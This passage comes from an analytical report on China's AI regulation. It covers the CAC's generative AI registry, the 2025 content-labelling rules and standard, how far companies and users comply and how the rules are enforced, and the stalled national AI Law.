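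Schaefer called the lists comprehensive, but they cover only what companies have filed. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products by July 2026. That is probably more than the two lists combined held at the time. If so, many of these products were on neither list, whether or not they should have been.

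### The lists since April 2025

Qian counted more than 6,000 entries on the two lists by November 2025. At the monthly rate Schaefer estimated, they would have had between 5,500 and 5,850, so her estimate was close but slightly low.

The CAC publishes its own totals for the generative AI list. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports the figures for 2025, which can be used to calculate those for the end of 2024.

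| Date | Services filed | Apps registered locally | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | 407 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | 1,183 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 2,200 |

Schaefer's figure of 505 probably combines the two columns. Otherwise, companies would have had to file about 200 services in the first few months of 2025, nearly half of that year's total. If the figure does combine them, the list more than quadrupled in a year and a half.

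She had predicted that competition would move from core models to applications, and that the registry would reflect this. The registry added 520 locally registered apps in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 330 in all of 2025. But filings also rose, from 446 to 497, although she had expected a slowdown in foundational tools. These counts are only a rough test of her prediction, because a filed service can be narrow rather than foundational. Qian's closer look at the leading developers gives the prediction more support, because their new filings had already slowed in 2025.

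### General-purpose tools and the 2023 forecast

In 2023, Schaefer thought the rules would steer companies towards narrow business uses for a while. Her data from two years later seem to contradict this. DeepSeek's model classed 939 tools as general-purpose and 1,114 as multimedia, together just under 55% of the total. No single industry had nearly as many. Schaefer concluded that Chinese companies were still competing over core technology and had not yet moved on to applications for particular sectors.

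The registry is a poor test of the forecast, though, because the Interim Measures exempt in-house systems. If a carmaker trains a model on its own customer data for its own staff, the model never appears on a list. Qian therefore thinks business tools make up a larger share of the market than of the records. Bit Wise thought the tough review of public chatbots might lead some companies to focus more on business customers, as Schaefer had forecast. Many businesses were already using generative AI by then. Triolo and Schaefer cite Alibaba's claim that 90,000 enterprises were using Qwen in May 2024.

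The public could still use general chatbots under the rules. *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026) reports that China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, well over twice as many as a year earlier. ByteDance's general-purpose chatbot Doubao alone had more than 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026).

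## Content labels and the planned national AI law

People copy a public chatbot's answers and pictures to other websites, where readers may not realise that a machine made them. China requires companies to label such content with both visible marks and data hidden in the file. Earlier rules created this duty, but regulators did not spell out how to carry it out until 2025, when they issued another agency rule. The national AI law that Trivium China was calling "upcoming" in August 2023 was still unpublished then, and possibly unwritten.

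### A responsible party for everything online

Schaefer traced the labelling requirement in the April draft to a core principle of Chinese internet regulation, which she summed up as "no anonymity". She said on The China Project's podcast that regulators would ideally link every user and every piece of content to a responsible party. Real-name registration does this for people, and a connected car carries a chip registered to its owner. A label would link AI-generated content to the platform that produced it.

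She was not sure that regulators could enforce this, because text is harder to trace than a SIM card. A chatbot's interface may note that a machine wrote an answer, but the note is lost when someone pastes the answer elsewhere. She expected companies to first try to comply and regulators to then correct them, perhaps clarifying the rule later.

Daum pointed out that there were two labelling duties. One is to add a visible label showing viewers that the content is machine-generated. The other is to add a technical mark, which most users never see, that the authorities can use to find out which tool produced it. He also wondered how officials would apply the ban on removing labels. For example, he asked whether he would be liable for removing a tag he never knew was there if he reposted something that Schaefer had copied from an AI tool.

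### What the 2025 rules require

On 14 March 2025, the CAC and the agencies for industry, public security and broadcasting published detailed labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) reproduces Daum's website's translation. The rules divide the work among four groups:

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Services that generate content | Add a visible label where people could be misled (Art. 4) and a hidden label to every file's metadata (Art. 5) |
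| Platforms that publish content | Check the metadata, warn viewers and record their own details in the file (Art. 6) |
| App stores | Ask whether an app offers generative AI and check its labelling documents (Art. 7) |
| Users | Declare AI-generated content when posting it (Art. 10) |

Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. The word "maliciously" should protect Daum if he reposts a text without knowing where it came from.

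A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies the format of the labels. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates it in full. An image's label must say that AI generated or synthesised the image, in lettering whose height is at least 5% of the image's shortest side. A video must show a similar label at the start for at least two seconds. Text can carry a superscript "AI", and audio can carry either a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

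The visible label is required only where content might confuse or mislead the public. But the standard lists chatbots, writing tools, image generators and music generators among the typical cases, so few consumer services could safely omit it.

The hidden label goes into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with a picture or video. It records whether the content is AI-generated, which company generated it and the unique number the company gave it. It also has fields for the name of the platform that published the file and the platform's own number for it. Companies may add a watermark to the content itself, but the standard doesn't require one.

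When someone uploads a file, the platform checks it for this hidden label. If it finds one, it tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it may be. If there is no label or declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it tells viewers that the content is suspected of being AI-generated.

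### Trivium on the final rules

Trivium China's free note *CAC finalizes AI labeling rules* (15 March 2025) found that the rules had changed very little since the September 2024 draft. The Interim Measures, by contrast, were heavily revised. One likely reason for the difference is that companies helped earlier with the labeling rules. In a February 2026 article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, the CAC official Yu Yonghe says that leading platforms took part in pilot tests of the system.

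The note's main point was that regulators had issued a rule and a matching technical standard at the same time. Trivium said this rarely happens and took it as a sign of closer coordination between policymakers and technical experts. Geopolitechs argued that such a standard can matter more than the law to a company's compliance staff because it answers their practical questions. Companies therefore had written guidance almost six months before they had to comply, whereas Schaefer had expected clarity to come through enforcement.

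Trivium also thought Chinese AI rules were "all but guaranteed" to emphasize tracing content more than rules elsewhere, because regulators feared that AI-generated content would violate censorship rules. A comparison with Europe supports the prediction. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a mark that the American AI company is introducing to comply with the EU's AI Act. The mark can show that Anthropic's Claude model was probably involved in writing a text, but it contains nothing that identifies the user or the conversation. The Chinese label gives each file its own number, which investigators could presumably match against the AI provider's records.

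The explanation is probably right but incomplete. Yu, who heads the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, lists disinformation, fraud and national security among the reasons for labelling. He also says that the CAC chose to have files record only the last platform they passed through, because recording every platform would have cost platforms too much. Regulators wanted to trace content but accepted less traceability to save companies money.

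### A copied paragraph and a downloaded image

A chatbot company can meet its labeling duty by permanently displaying "AI-generated" at the bottom of the screen instead of putting a label in the text. If it offers a download, copy or export function, the resulting file must contain a visible label. But if a user selects a paragraph about a cancer treatment by hand and pastes it into a post on Weibo, a social media platform, the user doesn't create a file, so the pasted text has neither a label nor metadata.

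Weibo now depends on the user to declare where the paragraph came from. If the user doesn't, Weibo has to add a notice only if it detects signs of AI, and Yu says the system doesn't require platforms to run such detection. Schaefer's objection therefore still holds for text two years after she made it, because the 2025 rules make the user responsible for a missing label but don't ensure that the label stays with the text.

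The kind of watermark that Anthropic describes would survive copying because it is in the choice of words. A language model often has several equally good options for its next word. Normally a random number determines which one it uses, but with a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words do. Anyone with the key can later check whether the words fit the pattern. A single paragraph may be too short to give a clear result, and rewriting every word removes the watermark. According to Yu, watermarks are optional because they are too complex for many small and medium-sized platforms.

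If an AI-generated image measures 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the label text in its corner must be at least 52 pixels high. The downloaded file also contains a hidden label, and TC260 has published a guide to writing it into JPEG, PNG and other common formats, according to Digital Policy Alert. When the user uploads the picture to Xiaohongshu, the social media app known abroad as Rednote, the app can read the hidden label, warn viewers and add its own name. If someone later reposts the file on Weibo, Weibo's name replaces Xiaohongshu's, but the name of the company that generated the picture remains.

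This works only while people pass on the original file. A screenshot creates a new file without the hidden label, though the words in the corner are still visible. If the user crops out those words, the platform again has to rely on a declaration or its own detection.

A company may also give a user a picture without the visible label if the user asks for it and the company's terms explain the user's duty to label the picture. The company must keep a log for at least six months. The hidden label has to stay in the file, so the platform should still recognise the picture unless someone has removed the metadata. The system can therefore trace an honest user's picture quite well, but it is much weaker against someone who wants to deceive.

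### Compliance since September 2025

By early September, big companies including DeepSeek, Zhipu, SenseTime, Douyin and Xiaohongshu had already introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools (Caixin Global, 2025). Douyin promised to add labels when creators did not, according to Jiemian's *China enforces AI labeling rules as deepfakes proliferate*.

Yu reports that within four months, major AI services had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content and supplied over a billion labelled files, and publishing platforms had added notices to more than 220 million items. Most of the 150 billion pieces were probably on-screen answers, which lose their label when someone copies them. The 220 million notices work out at about 1.8 million a day, but nobody knows how many AI-generated items people posted, so the share that platforms caught is unknown.

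Yu also cites a survey by TC260's secretariat in which 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels and 60% found them helpful. This is reasonable evidence that people see the labels, but the survey doesn't cover unlabeled content.

In early 2026, ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* described an abundance of unlabelled AI videos on Chinese social media. Qian, whose registry analysis appeared in the previous section, still found many on WeChat and Xiaohongshu in early June. Her study for the Oxford China Policy Lab, *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), is the fullest account of how companies and users have responded. Her own checks were informal, so they show that unlabelled videos were easy to find but not how common they were.

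Qian shows that companies use the exemption for unlabelled output commercially. ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina puts visible watermarks on free users' content but not on paying customers'. The company's overseas video service, Seedance 2.0, adds no watermark by default, and people in China can reach it by using a VPN to get around the country's internet blocks. Others buy watermark removal on the shopping site Taobao or download free removal tools.

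Automatic detection can't make up for missing labels. Qian cites research in which commercial detectors identified 91% of fully AI-generated images but only 55% of real images that AI had partly altered. Platforms have also flagged so much human art as AI-generated that some artists now livestream themselves at work to prove they made it. Stricter detection would catch more unlabelled content but would also produce more false accusations.

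Regulators have responded with campaigns. In spring 2026, they removed more than 98,000 accounts for posting unlabelled AI content, according to the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor. Lexology's *China makes AI labelling a compliance priority for online platforms* (2026) reported in May that the CAC was expanding enforcement. The volume of content makes enforcement difficult, though. Qian compares an earlier campaign, which removed 960,000 items of all kinds in two months, with the more than 130 million videos that people in China upload every day.

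She concludes that regulators don't expect full compliance and use campaigns to keep violations within tolerable limits. This is close to what Schaefer called "regulation via enforcement". The 2025 standard specified what a label looks like but not how much unlabelled content a platform must detect, so companies still have to learn from the campaigns how much effort is enough.

### Trivium's notes on the AI Law

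By Trivium's count, the labelling rules were China's fourth set of AI rules, and agencies issued all four. The State Council had proposed a single AI Law in June 2023 to unify the approach, according to *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024). That August, Trivium China's *An artificial artificial intelligence law* (2023) reported that debate on the "upcoming" law was well underway. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, had just released a model draft, on the same day the Interim Measures took effect. Trivium noted that the draft was hypothetical and that policymakers had not written it.

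The law firm Akin Gump's note *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) interpreted the State Council's 2024 plan as a commitment to send a draft AI law to the legislature that year. But in May 2025, Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) found that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder" in the new annual plan, though Trivium still called it upcoming.

The legislature then added AI to an existing statute, the Cybersecurity Law. On 23 October 2025, Trivium China's *Amended Cybersecurity Law to include provision addressing AI* (2025) reported on draft amendments about to go through a second review. An's *China to Update Cybersecurity Law to Keep Pace With AI Boom* reported that the AI provision promised support for basic research, key technologies and infrastructure, along with stronger ethical standards and safety regulation. The Standing Committee adopted the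 amendments five days later, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. The AI provision is a statement of policy and does not set detailed duties for companies.

Trivium China reported that the justice minister promised in March 2026 only to speed up research on the law, an early stage for a law that was supposedly ready for the legislature two years before. The State Council's 2026 agenda, published in May, seemed more ambitious. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) summarised it as a plan to accelerate "comprehensive AI legislation". But the same summary listed an amendment to the Road Traffic Safety Law as due to go to the legislature, and included no such step for the AI legislation.

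"Comprehensive AI legislation" may not mean a single law. Chambers, a legal guide, describes a shift from the standalone law planned earlier towards developing AI within the existing legal system. In late 2026, the AI Law was still an intention, with no official bill on the public record. Trivium's reports of slow progress were accurate, but its early description of the law as upcoming looks optimistic three years later.

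### What a statute would add

The labelling measures are agency rules and set no penalties of their own. Article 13 leaves violations to be handled under other laws and rules. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, a departmental rule can introduce only warnings, public criticism and limited fines, while a statute could set fines large enough to matter to a company like ByteDance.

The law could also create a real licensing system. Agencies can't establish a new licence by departmental rule, which may be one reason the CAC's review of chatbots is officially a filing, though it works much like a licence. A second scholars' draft, published by several institutes and universities in April 2024, would have required licences only for AI activities on a "negative list" of restricted uses. According to Akin Gump, other activities would only have needed registration, to spare companies excessive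 compliance costs.

Finally, a statute could settle questions that the agencies have avoided. One is Daum's question about training data, which is still open because the Interim Measures forbid developers to infringe copyright but can't change what copyright protects. Another is how to divide responsibilities between agencies. On labelling, Qian finds that the CAC concentrates on companies while the Ministry of Public Security pursues people who spread AI-generated fake news, but that it is unclear how the two coordinate or refer cases to each other.

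Beijing nevertheless has good reasons to wait. Schaefer's argument about speed applies in reverse to a statute, because the legislature would have to correct any mistake in it. Existing rules already give officials a registry, a pre-launch review and a labelling system. A statute would also force a decision on copyright and liability while companies and rights holders still disagree. These reasons are inferences from how the system works, since the government has not published its own.

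### Another rule in the meantime

The 2026 rules on human-like AI services continue the "small, fast, flexible" approach that Trivium noted, which is close to Daum's idea of patching. Chambers quotes a definition covering services that imitate human thinking and communication and engage users emotionally, such as AI companions and virtual idols. The Interim Measures already applied to much of this. The new rules deal with the emotional relationship that a user may form with such a service.

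Trivium expects a bigger change in how China controls new models. On 29 June 2026, a State Council meeting led by Premier Li Qiang called for better systems for AI testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) concluded that Beijing was "getting ready to gate model releases". This reads a lot into a general instruction, especially as the CAC already tests public chatbots before launch, mainly for the content of their output. If Trivium is right, the new tests would presumably cover other dangers too. The State Council would not have to wait for an AI Law to introduce them, because it can create a licence by regulation where no statute covers the matter.
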